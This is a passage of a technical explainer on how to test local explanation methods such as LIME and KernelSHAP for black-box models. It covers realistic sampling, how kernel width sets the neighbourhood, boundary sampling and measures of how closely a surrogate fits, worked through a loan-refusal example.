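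For photographs, the equivalent fix is inpainting, in which a second network fills a hidden region with plausible content. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) replaces LIME's flat patches of colour with content generated by a network called LaMa. The paper measures realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images as represented by an image-recognition network. Lower scores mean the sets are more similar. The paper's method, LILI, scored 6.7 and ordinary LIME scored 30.5. An older inpainting network scored 56.5, worse than flat colour, so inpainting does not by itself guarantee realism.

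The explanations improved less than the pictures did. Lindl and colleagues cropped each photograph to the region that the explanation marked as important, then scored how confidently the network still classified it, with a bonus for small crops. Lower scores are better, and over 100 photographs the best version of LILI averaged −1.82 and LIME −1.63. Agreement between repeated runs fell slightly, from 0.889 to 0.852 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

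A realistic sample is useless if it still contains the feature that was supposed to be missing. In one photograph, LIME had hidden three rose hips, but the mask left a thin line of red at their edges, and LaMa used it to paint the rose hips back in. Hiding a few extra pixels around each region solved this, although the average score was best with 3 extra pixels, and with 8 it was worse than with none. A realism score can't detect the problem, because an inpainting network that restored every object perfectly would get the best FID. The tester has to look at some of the samples and confirm that the hidden object is gone.

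### Conditional sampling

For tables, the main proposal is to choose the missing values in the light of the ones that are present. If KernelSHAP keeps an age of 22, it should draw the occupation from those that 22-year-olds have. This is conditional sampling, and it returns to the definition from which Lundberg and Lee started:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | the features in S have the applicant's values ]

Aas and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP assumes feature independence only when it fills in the missing values, so a user can replace that step and keep the rest of the method unchanged.

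There are several ways to estimate the conditional distribution. The simplest treats the data as a multidimensional bell curve, for which standard formulas exist. With two standardised features correlated at 0.95, if x₁ = 1 then x₂ has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.31. For skewed features, a Gaussian copula reshapes each one into a bell curve, draws the values, and converts them back. A third method takes the missing values from real records, giving more weight to those that resemble the applicant on the features being kept. It worked well with up to three kept features, but with more there were too few similar records, and the bell curve did better. A combined version switches between these two methods. The R package shapr implements all of them.

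In a simulation with three features and a linear model, ordinary KernelSHAP was less accurate than all of these alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. That threshold shows only which method was more accurate, not by how much. In the two-feature example below, a correlation of 0.05 would move each attribution by just 0.025. The simulation also treats the conditional values as the true ones, so KernelSHAP was bound to be less accurate as soon as the features were related. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a tester should want those values.

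### True to the model or true to the data?

Suppose that f(x) = x₁ and the model ignores x₂ completely. The correlation is 0.95, both features average 0, and the instance is (1, 1). With conditional sampling, knowing x₂ = 1 leads us to expect x₁ = 0.95, so

- v(nothing) = 0
- v(x₁) = 1
- v(x₂) = 0.95
- v(both) = 1

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. For x₁ this gives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.95) = 0.525, and for x₂ it gives ½(0.95 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.475. With independent replacement, v(x₂) is 0, so the attributions are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

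*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) addresses this disagreement. Some researchers object that conditional values credit features the model doesn't use, like x₂ here, while others object that independent replacement queries the model on impossible data. Chen and colleagues think both objections are factually correct and that the choice between the methods depends on what the explanation is for.

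Chen and colleagues illustrate the first objection with a model that predicts whether somebody will die within five years, trained on age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Independent replacement gave body mass index no credit, while conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with features the model does use. This can help somebody who suspects that a model is reconstructing a forbidden feature, such as ethnicity, from permitted ones. They acknowledge that simpler correlation checks can find such proxies too.

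For a loan refusal, they recommend independent replacement. They trained a logistic regression on records from a lending website, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and set the features to their averages one after another in each order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the independent ranking. For this kind of model, though, that result follows almost directly from the formula, because a feature's independent Shapley value, on the log-odds scale, is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The experiment confirms that the ranking does what its formula implies, but it can't show that the ranking is right for models with thresholds or interactions, where extrapolation causes the problems.

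The legal argument for independent replacement is stronger. The commentary on Regulation B limits the reasons in the applicant's letter to factors the lender actually scored, but a conditional attribution of 0.475 could lead the lender to list x₂ as a reason.

Conditional values did better than independent replacement in an experiment on genes. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40. This is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next, who cares about the disease rather than one fitted model. But independent replacement recovered about as many once the researchers switched to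 an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads the credit. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead argues that the answer depends on why the features are related. If a common cause produces both, setting one by hand doesn't change the other, and the causal values equal those from independent replacement. If each influences the other, the causal values equal the conditional ones. When only x₁ influences x₂, the causal values also depend on the direction of influence. However, a causal diagram of the lender's features is usually even harder for a tester to get than a sample of its customers.

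An exact rule between columns is a simpler case because the tester doesn't have to estimate the link. *RelShap* (2026) works through an example in which x₁ determines x₂, as a postcode determines a region. Suppose f = 2x₁ + 4x₂, the averages of x₁ and x₂ are 4.5 and 2.5, and the instance is (6, 4). Independent replacement gives attributions of 3 and 6. If the method instead fills in x₂ from the rule whenever x₁ is known, the attributions become 6 and 3, which reverses their order. The rule can't fill in x₁ from x₂, because several postcodes share a region. When only x₂ is known, the method in the example draws x₁ from all records, so some of the resulting pairs still break the rule.

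Most users get independent replacement without choosing it, because recent releases of widely used tools make it the default (*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, 2026). People may also find it easier to follow. In a study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to the version that draws every missing feature separately, which also produces the most impossible inputs. That clarity is a poor reason to choose the method if its numbers come from f's behaviour on people who can't exist.

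Independent replacement is the better starting point for a tester who wants to know what the black box does, because a feature that f ignores should get zero attribution. The tester should then make the replacements as realistic as possible, by choosing background rows compatible with the applicant, and also compute the conditional values. If the two sets of attributions lead to the same shortlist, the unrealistic samples probably had little effect on it. If the attributions differ, as with 1 and 0 against 0.525 and 0.475, f may use only one of two related features, or it may behave strangely on mismatched pairs. The tester can check directly for strange behaviour by comparing f's outputs on realistic and unrealistic samples that have the same value of x₁.

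When that leaves the matter unsettled, reporting related features as a group is safer, as Aas and colleagues also propose. In the example, the pair gets a total of 1 under either method. With more features, the totals can differ, but they still agree if f is linear and the pair is independent of the other features. The applicant would learn that income and credit limit together raised the score by a certain amount, but not which of them the model had used.

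## Is the neighbourhood really local?

Realistic samples can still be too far from the instance. LIME fits a straight line to f over the region where its weights are large. If f bends within that region, the slope of the line can differ from the slope of f at x, or even have the opposite sign.

The function f(x) = x³ − x shows how this happens. At x = 0 its slope is −1, so a small increase in x lowers the output. Suppose a tester draws samples z from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation s, weights them equally and fits a line by least squares. The slope of the line is the covariance of z and f(z) divided by the variance of z:

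(E[z⁴] − E[z²]) / E[z²] = (3s⁴ − s²) / s² = 3s² − 1

This is also the average slope of f over the samples, since the slope of f at z is 3z² − 1. As s grows, more samples land on the outer parts of the curve, where f rises steeply. Above s = 0.58, these rises outweigh the fall in the middle, and the fitted slope becomes positive.

The line's R² is (3s² − 1)² / (15s⁴ − 6s² + 1).

| s | Fitted slope (true slope −1) | R² |
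|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.45 | −0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +2.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | +11.00 | 0.56 |

A tester who increased s from 1 to 2 would see the fit improve while the slope moved further from the truth. An R² of about 0.4 can occur with a slope of −0.39 or +2. Checking the gap between the line and the curve at the instance would not help either, because both pass through the origin at every s.

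### What LIME's defaults do

Sokol and colleagues describe LIME as sampling around the instance when binning is off. According to LIME's documentation, however, the software by default centres its samples on each numeric feature's training average, and centres them on the instance only if the user turns on the sample_around_instance option.

The software's kernel is also wider than the one in LIME's original paper. In a copy of the code on uithub, the text and image modules take the square root of exp(−D²/σ²), which gives exp(−D²/2σ²). *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) gives the same formula as LIME's default for tables. A sample at distance σ therefore gets a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.37. For the two features with a correlation of 0.95, unrealistic samples would carry about 36% of the weight under this kernel, compared with 26% under the original paper's formula. These settings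 are unlikely to have changed recently, since a 2025 check by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dated the repository's latest change to July 2024.

These defaults determine how local the neighbourhood is. Multiplying a bell curve by a bell-shaped kernel of width σ gives another bell curve. If the features are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the weighted samples have a variance of σ² / (σ² + 1) on each feature, and their centre lies 1 / (σ² + 1) of the way from the training average to the instance. The default σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, so with 12 features σ² is 6.75. The weighting therefore cuts the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.93 and moves the centre only 13% of the way to the instance.

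| Number of features | Weighted standard deviation | Movement of the centre towards the instance | Fitted slope of x³ − x at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 64% | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 47% | +0.59 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 13% | +1.61 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 6% | +1.83 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2% | +1.95 |

In the last column, f depends only on x. Adding eleven irrelevant features still changes the fitted slope from +0.08 to +1.61, because the default width grows with the number of features.

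The displaced centre also causes errors. At x = 2 the true slope is 11. With 12 features and the default centre, the fitted slope is 1.8, because most of the weight is on people close to the average. Centring the samples on the instance gives 13.6, which is much closer but still too high.

At LIME's default width, distant samples get too much weight. Even when the samples are centred on the instance, one at a typical distance has a weight of about 0.41, however many features there are. As the number of features grows, the distances also become more alike, so the weights favour nearby samples less and less. Stadler and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that many samples are so far away that their weight is barely above zero.

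Drawing more samples won't correct a neighbourhood that is too wide. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficients from LIME's default method for tables settle on values that depend on the method's settings. A larger sample therefore only makes the estimate for the same neighbourhood more precise.

### Binned features, text and images

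Most users leave binning on, which makes the kernel width matter even less. LIME divides each numeric feature into quartiles, so a random sample falls outside the applicant's bin on about nine of the twelve features. Each mismatch multiplies the sample's weight by 0.93, so weighting lowers the average number of mismatches only from 9 to 8.8.

For one binned feature, the width has no effect. Suppose the training values of x follow a standard normal distribution. One bin runs from −0.67 to 0, and x³ − x averages about 0.25 inside it and −0.08 elsewhere, so an instance just below 0 gets a coefficient of about +0.34. An instance just above 0 falls in the next bin and gets about −0.34. Changing the width changes the weight of each group, but the surrogate still passes through both group averages. The width also has no effect with many features if f is the sum of their separate effects.

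Sokol and colleagues say that binning makes LIME implicitly local, because the surrogate uses only the bins that contain the instance. The applicant's own bin is a local region, but LIME compares it with all the other bins, including the furthest. Testing whether a binned explanation is local therefore requires varying the bins as well as the width. Using ten bins instead of four lowers the coefficient just below 0 from 0.34 to 0.14.

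For text, LIME measures distance by the share of words it has deleted. At the default width, a sample with half its words missing has a weight of 0.50, and one with 90% missing has a weight of 0.02, so the weights favour samples close to the original. For images, LIME hides each region with a probability of one half, so nearly all samples are about equally far from the original. With 50 regions, the weighting lowers the average number hidden only from 25 to about 24.

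Other software may use different defaults. DIANNA, a package that wraps LIME, sets a width of 25 for tables (*Source code for lime_tabular*). That is also LIME's default for text, where distances run from 0 to 100. With 12 standardised numeric features and binning off, a width of 25 gives each feature a weighted standard deviation of 0.999, so the weighting has almost no effect. The R package lime uses a different similarity measure for tables and, with binning off, draws samples differently. The tester should therefore record the width and also calculate each feature's weighted mean and standard deviation. If the weighted mean is far from the applicant's value, or the weighted standard deviation is close to that of the training data, the neighbourhood isn't local.

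### Sweeping the width

Stadler and colleagues point out that a tester who doesn't know the shape of f can't easily choose a sensible width, and that f may bend more in one region than in another. A width that works for one applicant can therefore fail for another. The practical solution is to try a range of widths for each explanation, for example from a twentieth of the default to four times the default, each about 1.5 times the last.

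For LIME on tables, this needs no extra queries. The width affects the weights but not the samples, so the tester can save f's outputs once and refit the surrogate at every width. At each width, the tester records the sign and rank of every coefficient, the local fit and the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ π(z))² / Σ π(z)²

This equals the number of samples if all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if one sample has nearly all the weight. The next table shows the expected results for x³ − x with one standardised feature and 5,000 samples centred on x = 0. LIME uses ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, so the table also includes ordinary least squares.

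| Kernel width | Slope, least squares | Slope, LIME's ridge | R² of the ridge fit | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.00 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 141 |
| 0.05 | −0.99 | −0.38 | 0.62 | 353 |
| 0.10 | −0.97 | −0.81 | 0.97 | 702 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.86 | 0.99 | 1,373 |
| 0.30 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.93 | 1,989 |
| 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 3,000 |
| 0.75 (default) | +0.08 | +0.08 | 0.01 | 3,842 |
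| 2.60 | +1.61 | +1.61 | 0.36 | 4,958 |

The explanation holds for widths between 0.10 and 0.30, where the slope stays between −0.75 and −0.86 and R² stays above 0.9. The default width is well outside this range. The tester can report that the output falls by roughly 0.8 per unit increase in x, for changes of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

When the neighbourhood is very narrow, LIME's slope shrinks to nearly zero, although the true slope is −1, because the weights are so small that the ridge penalty outweighs the data. LIME lets the user supply a different regression, so a tester studying narrow neighbourhoods should replace ridge regression with ordinary least squares. Even then, explanations from narrow neighbourhoods vary more between runs.

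Large widths are more misleading because the slope becomes steady again. It rises from +1.61 at a width of 2.6 to +1.97 at a width of 10, and it can never exceed +2, because by then all the samples count almost equally. A tester who looks only for a flat stretch in the plot might choose this one. An effective sample size close to 5,000 and a weighted standard deviation close to 1 show that the neighbourhood is not local.

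The narrowest neighbourhood isn't necessarily the best either. Suppose f also has a small ripple, 0.05 × sin(40x), which a model can pick up from noise in its training data. The exact slope at 0 is then +1, not −1. Least squares gives +0.45 with samples of standard deviation 0.02, and −0.97 with samples of standard deviation 0.1. The first estimate mostly reflects a ripple that never changes the output by more than 0.05, which a loan officer would rarely want to know about. Forests of decision trees are an extreme case, because their output moves in steps and the exact slope is zero almost everywhere.

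With many features, weighting is a wasteful way to get a narrow neighbourhood. To halve the standard deviation on 12 features, the tester needs a width of 0.58, which reduces 5,000 samples to an effective sample size of about 35 for estimating the surrogate's 13 coefficients. It's better to draw the samples from a narrower bell curve around the instance. SLDS LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood* mentions merging the sampling and weighting steps in this way. GLIME, a variant of LIME, does this, but each new width then needs new queries.

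The loan explanation passes the sweep. With the eight applicants from the worked example, a very narrow kernel gives coefficients of 0.35 for no job, 0.30 for the amount and 0.20 for age. Equal weights give 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. The order is the same throughout, and no coefficient moves by more than 0.05. But "near" here depends only on how many features have changed, however large each change is. The sweep compares the applicant with a 40-year-old at every width, so it can't show what would happen at 23.

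KernelSHAP has no width to adjust, so the tester varies the reference values instead, starting with the records most like the applicant and gradually adding others. For the function x³ − x at x = 0, a single reference value of 0.5 gives an attribution of +0.375, and a reference value of 1.5 gives −1.875, so even the sign depends on how far away the reference is.

### Fixed radius and OptiLIME

A simpler way to define the region is to standardise the features and draw samples evenly from within a fixed distance r of the instance. This gives a hard boundary that is easy to report, such as "within half a standard deviation". However, the same r gives a narrower neighbourhood on each feature when the table has more features. With r = 1, the samples' standard deviation on each feature is 0.58 if there is one feature and 0.27 if there are twelve. LIME's default neighbourhood instead becomes wider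 as features are added.

Choosing the radius or width with the best R² doesn't work well. Almost any smooth function looks straight at a small enough scale, so the narrowest neighbourhood tried will usually score best, unless a penalty or a ripple in the function interferes. OptiLIME (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) therefore balances local fit against stability. The user sets the required level of fit, and the method searches for the width that gives the most stable explanation at that level. Stadler and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation, because LIME has to be run many times.

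The target has to be high enough to rule out wide neighbourhoods. For x³ − x, R² is 0.35 at a width of 0.51, where the slope is −0.37, and again at a width of 2.22, where the slope is +1.49. The target alone doesn't show which width is right. A target of 0.9 avoids the problem because no wide neighbourhood reaches it, but the tester has to plot R² over the whole range of widths to know this. OptiLIME is therefore more useful for choosing a width within a range that has already passed the sweep than for replacing the sweep.

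### Sampling at the decision boundary

Another approach is to centre the neighbourhood on the nearest place where f's decision changes, instead of on the instance. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) generate points in an expanding sphere around the instance until one gets the opposite decision. They then sample evenly from a second sphere around that point and fit the surrogate to the samples. This guarantees examples of both decisions, which sampling around a clear-cut applicant does not.

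They tested the method on forests of 200 decision trees. They scored the surrogate by its AUC at telling f's two classes apart. For this test, they drew points evenly around each instance, within a radius of 5% of the distance from that instance to the furthest record.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, width tuned for the dataset | Boundary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
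| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width hardly helped. One width per dataset may be too crude, since f can bend differently around each applicant. Sokol and colleagues object that the experiments ran without binning, so the comparison doesn't apply to LIME as most people use it. The evaluation also somewhat favours the boundary method, because it measures how well a surrogate separates f's two decisions, not how well it reproduces changes in f's score. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is less relevant when the evaluation sphere is too small to reach the boundary.

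*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea. It generates 150 points around the instance and moves each one just far enough to change f's decision, then back just far enough to restore the original decision. This gives 150 pairs, with one point on each side of the boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to them is the surrogate. Three of the method's four versions need access to the model's internals, so an outsider can use only the fourth, which needs just the model's outputs.

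They compared ABLE with LIME on 18 neural networks, trained on six datasets. The average R² was 0.83 for the version of ABLE that needs only outputs, 0.88 to 0.91 for the other versions, and 0.50 for LIME. But they scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's samples were within 0.2 of the instance, while LIME's were spread much more widely, and narrowing the region can by itself raise R² substantially. On x³ − x, the same least-squares line scores 0.40 at s = 1 and 0.99 at s = 0.2. These figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from using the boundary. A fair comparison would score every surrogate on the same points.

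The radius had little effect. With 150 points, ABLE's average R² fell from 0.908 at a radius of 0.2 to 0.890 at a radius of 1. The version of ABLE that needs only the model's outputs took two to four seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Boundary points can also be unrealistic. The mushroom dataset has only categorical features, which Khadka and colleagues convert to numbers, so the smallest change that alters the decision may produce a mushroom halfway between two colours.

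A more basic objection is that the boundary may be far from the instance, and f may behave differently there. Suppose a lender gives each applicant the score x³ − x and refuses anyone who scores 1 or more. An applicant at x = 0 gets a loan, and the nearest boundary is at x = 1.32. The slope is +4.3 at the boundary but −1 at the applicant's position. An explanation based on the boundary would therefore be that raising x leads to a refusal, while one based on the applicant's position would be that raising x lowers the score. Both are true, the first for a large increase in x and the second for a small one.

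Boundary sampling therefore suits questions about the decision, such as which features separate refusal from approval, while sampling around the instance suits questions about the score. Either way, it is usually best to choose the region based on the question. If an applicant could realistically reduce the loan by up to 2,000, the tester should check whether the explanation holds over that range, even if it fits the model better over a change of 200.

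### When no range holds

For some functions, a linear explanation fails at every width. Suppose a model treats unusually small and unusually large loans as equally suspicious, and an applicant asks for exactly the usual amount. If the score rises in proportion to the distance from that amount, the slope fitted to symmetric samples is zero at every width. Because the slope is steady, the officer might conclude that the amount doesn't matter, although changing it in either direction would raise the score. R² is also zero at every width, which reveals the problem. The tester should therefore require a minimum fit as well as steady coefficients before accepting a range of widths.

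If no range passes, the tester should report which widths were tried, where the signs or ranks changed, and which claims held at every width, rather than pick the most convincing width or average the results. Averaging −0.86 and +1.61 for x³ − x gives about +0.38, which describes neither the narrow region nor the wide one. Often only some of the features fail. If the missing job stays first at every width while the amount and age swap places, the officer can still give the job as the main reason and leave the other two unranked.

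If a feature fails the test, the tester can plot f's output as that feature changes, with the others held fixed, which may show why. The tester can then fit a nonlinear surrogate, such as a small decision tree, or report separate slopes on either side of the instance. For the loan amount, the report could say that the score rises if the applicant asks for either more or less. If neither method fits, the tester should report that no simple explanation of this prediction passed the test.

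## Does the surrogate reproduce the black box?

Even with realistic samples and a properly local neighbourhood, the surrogate g may copy the black box f badly. To find out, the tester compares their outputs. The usual measure of local fit is the weighted R²:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average of f. An R² of 1 means that g matches f on every sample, and 0 means that g does no better than returning f̄ every time. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives the typical size of the error in the units of the score:

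RMSE = √[ Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z) ]

The tester can also compute the weighted share of samples on which f and g lead to the same decision, and the gap at the instance, which is the difference between g(x) and f(x). The table gives all four measures for the eight loan applicants, using LIME's weights.

| Surrogate | R² | RMSE | Same decision as f | Gap at the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
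| LIME, three features | 0.995 | 0.014 | 100% | 0.006 |
| KernelSHAP, three features | 0.966 | 0.035 | 97% | 0 |
| LIME, refitted with job and amount only | 0.85 | 0.073 | 94% | 0.042 |
| LIME, age deleted without refitting | 0.26 | 0.162 | 74% | 0.186 |
| The average score for everybody | 0 | 0.188 | 90% | 0.164 |

The last surrogate ignores the features and always predicts the average score, 0.74, which is a refusal. It still agrees with f on 90% of decisions, because the applicants whom f refuses have 90% of the weight. Reporting agreement separately for refusals and loans exposes this, since the surrogate agrees with f on 100% of refusals and 0% of loans.

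KernelSHAP's gap is zero by construction, so it isn't evidence that the surrogate reproduces the black box. The attributions overestimate the score of all six applicants between the two extremes by 0.05, which changes the predicted decision for one of them from a loan to a refusal. As Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out, KernelSHAP's regression isn't meant to copy f near x. A poor local fit is therefore a reason not to use the attributions to predict f's scores, but it doesn't make them wrong as Shapley values.

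The two LIME rows with job and amount differ only in how the feature list was shortened. LIME refits its coefficients after choosing K features, but a dashboard that hides the smallest bar leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The tester should score the version that the loan officer sees.

R² and RMSE can also conflict. If f hardly varies near the applicant, a surrogate that ignores every feature can have an RMSE of only 0.01 and still have an R² of zero. Reporting the standard deviation of f over the same samples helps, because it equals the RMSE of a surrogate that always returns the average.

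None of the four measures shows whether g credits the right features. For the model that uses only x₁, suppose x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.95. The surrogate ½x₁ + ½x₂ gives half the credit to a feature that f doesn't use, but its R² on realistic samples is 0.975, and its gap at the instance (1, 1) is zero. If x₁ and x₂ were sampled independently, its R² would be only 0.5, but many of those samples would be unrealistic.

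### A poor fit with the right slope

A low R² doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong. Suppose that f(x) = x² and the instance is x = 1, where the true slope is 2. The tester draws samples from a bell curve centred on 1 with standard deviation s, and fits a line by least squares. Writing each sample as z = 1 + su, where u is a standard normal variable, gives

f(z) = 1 + 2su + s²u²

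The s²u² term makes the curve bend. It is symmetric around the instance, so it doesn't tilt the line, and the slope is exactly 2 for every s. Its average is s², so the line sits s² above the curve at x = 1. The line explains 4s² of the variance and leaves 2s⁴ unexplained, so R² = 2 / (2 + s²).

| s | Fitted slope (true slope 2) | R² | RMSE | Gap at the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
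| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 5.66 | 4 |

Rejecting every explanation with an R² below 0.5 would throw out a correct slope in the last row. However, that slope is correct only for small changes. If x rises from 1 to 3, the line predicts an increase of 4, but f increases by 8.

A good score can just as easily go with a wrong slope. If the samples are centred on 0.5 instead of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted line is g(z) = z. Its slope is 1, half the true value. R² is 0.67, the same as for the correct slope in the middle row, and the gap is exactly zero because the line happens to cross the curve at x = 1. (The cubic x³ − x had no gap at its instance either, even when the slope had the wrong sign.)

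When the fit is poor, the tester should look at the errors before discarding the explanation. For x², plotting f(z) − g(z) against each feature would show a U shape, which suggests a bend rather than random scatter. The tester can then refit in a smaller region. If the slope stays the same while R² rises, the officer can report the direction of the effect and its size for small changes, but shouldn't use g to predict scores further away.

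### Fresh samples from a fixed region

A surrogate usually matches the black box better on the samples used to fit it than on new ones. In the earlier example with 12 features, halving the width of the neighbourhood left an effective sample size of about 35 for 13 coefficients. An ordinary regression of that size has an average R² of about 0.35 even when the scores it is fitted to are random numbers. With plenty of samples, the difference between performance on the original samples and on new ones nearly disappears. In the experiments that Koriche and colleagues ran with 5,000 samples and five coefficients, the average squared error on new samples stayed within 0.005 of the error on the original ones.

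The choice of region usually matters more. The line g(z) = z has an R² of 0.67 on its own samples, which are centred on 0.5. On new samples with the same standard deviation but centred on the instance, its R² is 0.61, while the best line for that region scores 0.89. To compare surrogates this way, the tester has to choose a region before running any explainer, such as all realistic applicants within 2,000 of the requested amount, and then score every surrogate on the same points.

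Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, came close to this design. They explained three kinds of classifier on five datasets. For each explanation they drew 50,000 new samples within a set distance of the instance, using a kernel equivalent to LIME's, and computed the RMSE between the probabilities from f and g. They compared LIME with LEMON, which draws its samples directly from a ball around the instance and fits a linear surrogate, and with their own method, HF-LIME. HF-LIME draws samples as LEMON does, but its surrogate consists of straight pieces that can bend at chosen values of a feature. These are some of the average errors for the credit dataset:

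| Black box | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 |
| Random forest | 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Neural network | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Neural network | 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

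Averaged over all the datasets and widths, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON and HF-LIME use the same kind of samples, so the 32% is a fair estimate of how much the bends reduce the error. The 47% is harder to interpret because the test region was not independent of the explainers. The test samples were new, but they came from the distribution LEMON had trained on, while LIME had trained on samples scattered over the whole feature space.

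Still, an unfair test alone can't explain LIME's worst results. A surrogate that always returned 0.5 could never have an RMSE above 0.5, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. LIME's average RMSE was above 0.5 in 14 of the 90 combinations of dataset, classifier and width, and reached 0.985 in one.

Comparing a linear surrogate with a flexible one on the same samples also helps diagnose a poor fit. For the forest at a width of 1.0, adding bends to the surrogate halves the error, so the linear surrogate was too simple. For the neural network, adding bends reduces the error only from 0.250 to 0.234. The network's outputs must vary in a way that these bends don't capture, so shrinking the region is more likely to help.

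The study also includes a low RMSE that may mean very little. For a naive Bayes classifier on the breast cancer data, LEMON's RMSE was 0.263 at a width of 1.0 but only 0.001 at the default width of about 4. A linear surrogate would be unlikely to fit better over a much larger region unless f returns almost the same probability nearly everywhere in it, in which case a constant would fit just as well. The reader can't check whether this happened without the standard deviation of f.

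A low error for g also doesn't guarantee that the displayed numbers are right. HF-LIME treats the coefficient of each hinge term, such as max(0, z − 5), as that term's contribution, then aggregates the contributions of terms that involve the same feature. Suppose a score rises by 0.3 for each unit that feature z moves away from 5 in either direction, so that g(z) = 0.3 · max(0, z − 5) + 0.3 · max(0, 5 − z). This surrogate could match f perfectly, but if the aggregation is a plain sum, the feature gets 0.6, although the slope is 0.3 above 5 and −0.3 below it.

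### Inputs that share the applicant's explanation

Local fit averages the error over the whole neighbourhood, but a loan officer who reads "no job, amount over 5,000" is more likely to assume only that other applicants with those two features would get much the same result. Koriche and colleagues test this assumption with a measure they call the relevance error. They take all the samples z to which the surrogate gives the same output as to x, and compare f(z) with f(x). The relevance error is the share of these samples for which f makes a different decision or, if f outputs a probability, the average of (f(z) − f(x))².

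In the loan example, suppose the surrogate uses only job and amount and must return exactly 0.90 for the applicant. Weighted least squares gives coefficients of 0.365 for no job and 0.315 for the amount. The surrogate also returns 0.90 for a 40-year-old who has no job and wants the same loan, but f gives that person 0.70. The applicant has weight 1 and the 40-year-old has weight ¼, so the relevance error is ¼ × 0.2² / 1¼ = 0.008. If the output is the decision, the relevance error is zero, because the lender refuses both people.

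Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is extremely hard for a neural network. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the ordinary fit error, which is the average of (f(z) − g(z))², and prove that it limits the relevance error. The proof is short. Call the set of samples with the same surrogate output as x the matching set, and let P be its probability. On this set g(z) = g(x), and the method forces g(x) to equal f(x), so g's error there is exactly the difference between f(z) and f(x). The fit error over all samples includes this part, so it is at least P times the relevance error. Hence

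relevance error ≤ fit error / P

For the surrogate with job and amount, the fit error is 0.0066 and P is 0.64. The limit is 0.0102, and the true value is 0.008.

Koriche and colleagues work with yes-or-no features that change independently of one another. Each keeps the applicant's value with probability 1 / (1 + e^−σ). Here σ measures concentration, so a larger σ means a narrower neighbourhood, the opposite of LIME's kernel width. Any sample that keeps all k features in the explanation belongs to the matching set, so P is at least (1 + e^−σ)^−k, and

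relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fit error

With σ = 1 and k = 5, the factor is about 4.8. It falls to 1.3 at σ = 3 and rises to 32 at σ = 0, where samples are spread evenly over all possible inputs.

A small fit error guarantees a small relevance error, but a surrogate with a large fit error can still describe the matching samples well if the error comes from samples outside the matching set. The limit this places on relevance error is also often too loose to be useful. On the income dataset Adult, the best explanation had a fit error of 0.152, which allows a relevance error of up to 0.73, but the measured relevance error was only 0.094.

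A tester who can query f can estimate a given explanation's relevance error just by sampling, without relying on the limit, even though finding the best explanation is hard. With σ = 1 and k = 5, at least a fifth of the samples belong to the matching set on average, so 5,000 samples leave an average of at least 1,000 to compare with the applicant.

### How LIME fared

The guarantee doesn't cover LIME because LIME doesn't require g(x) to equal f(x). If they differ, g's error on the matching set no longer measures the difference between f(z) and f(x), so the first step of the proof fails.

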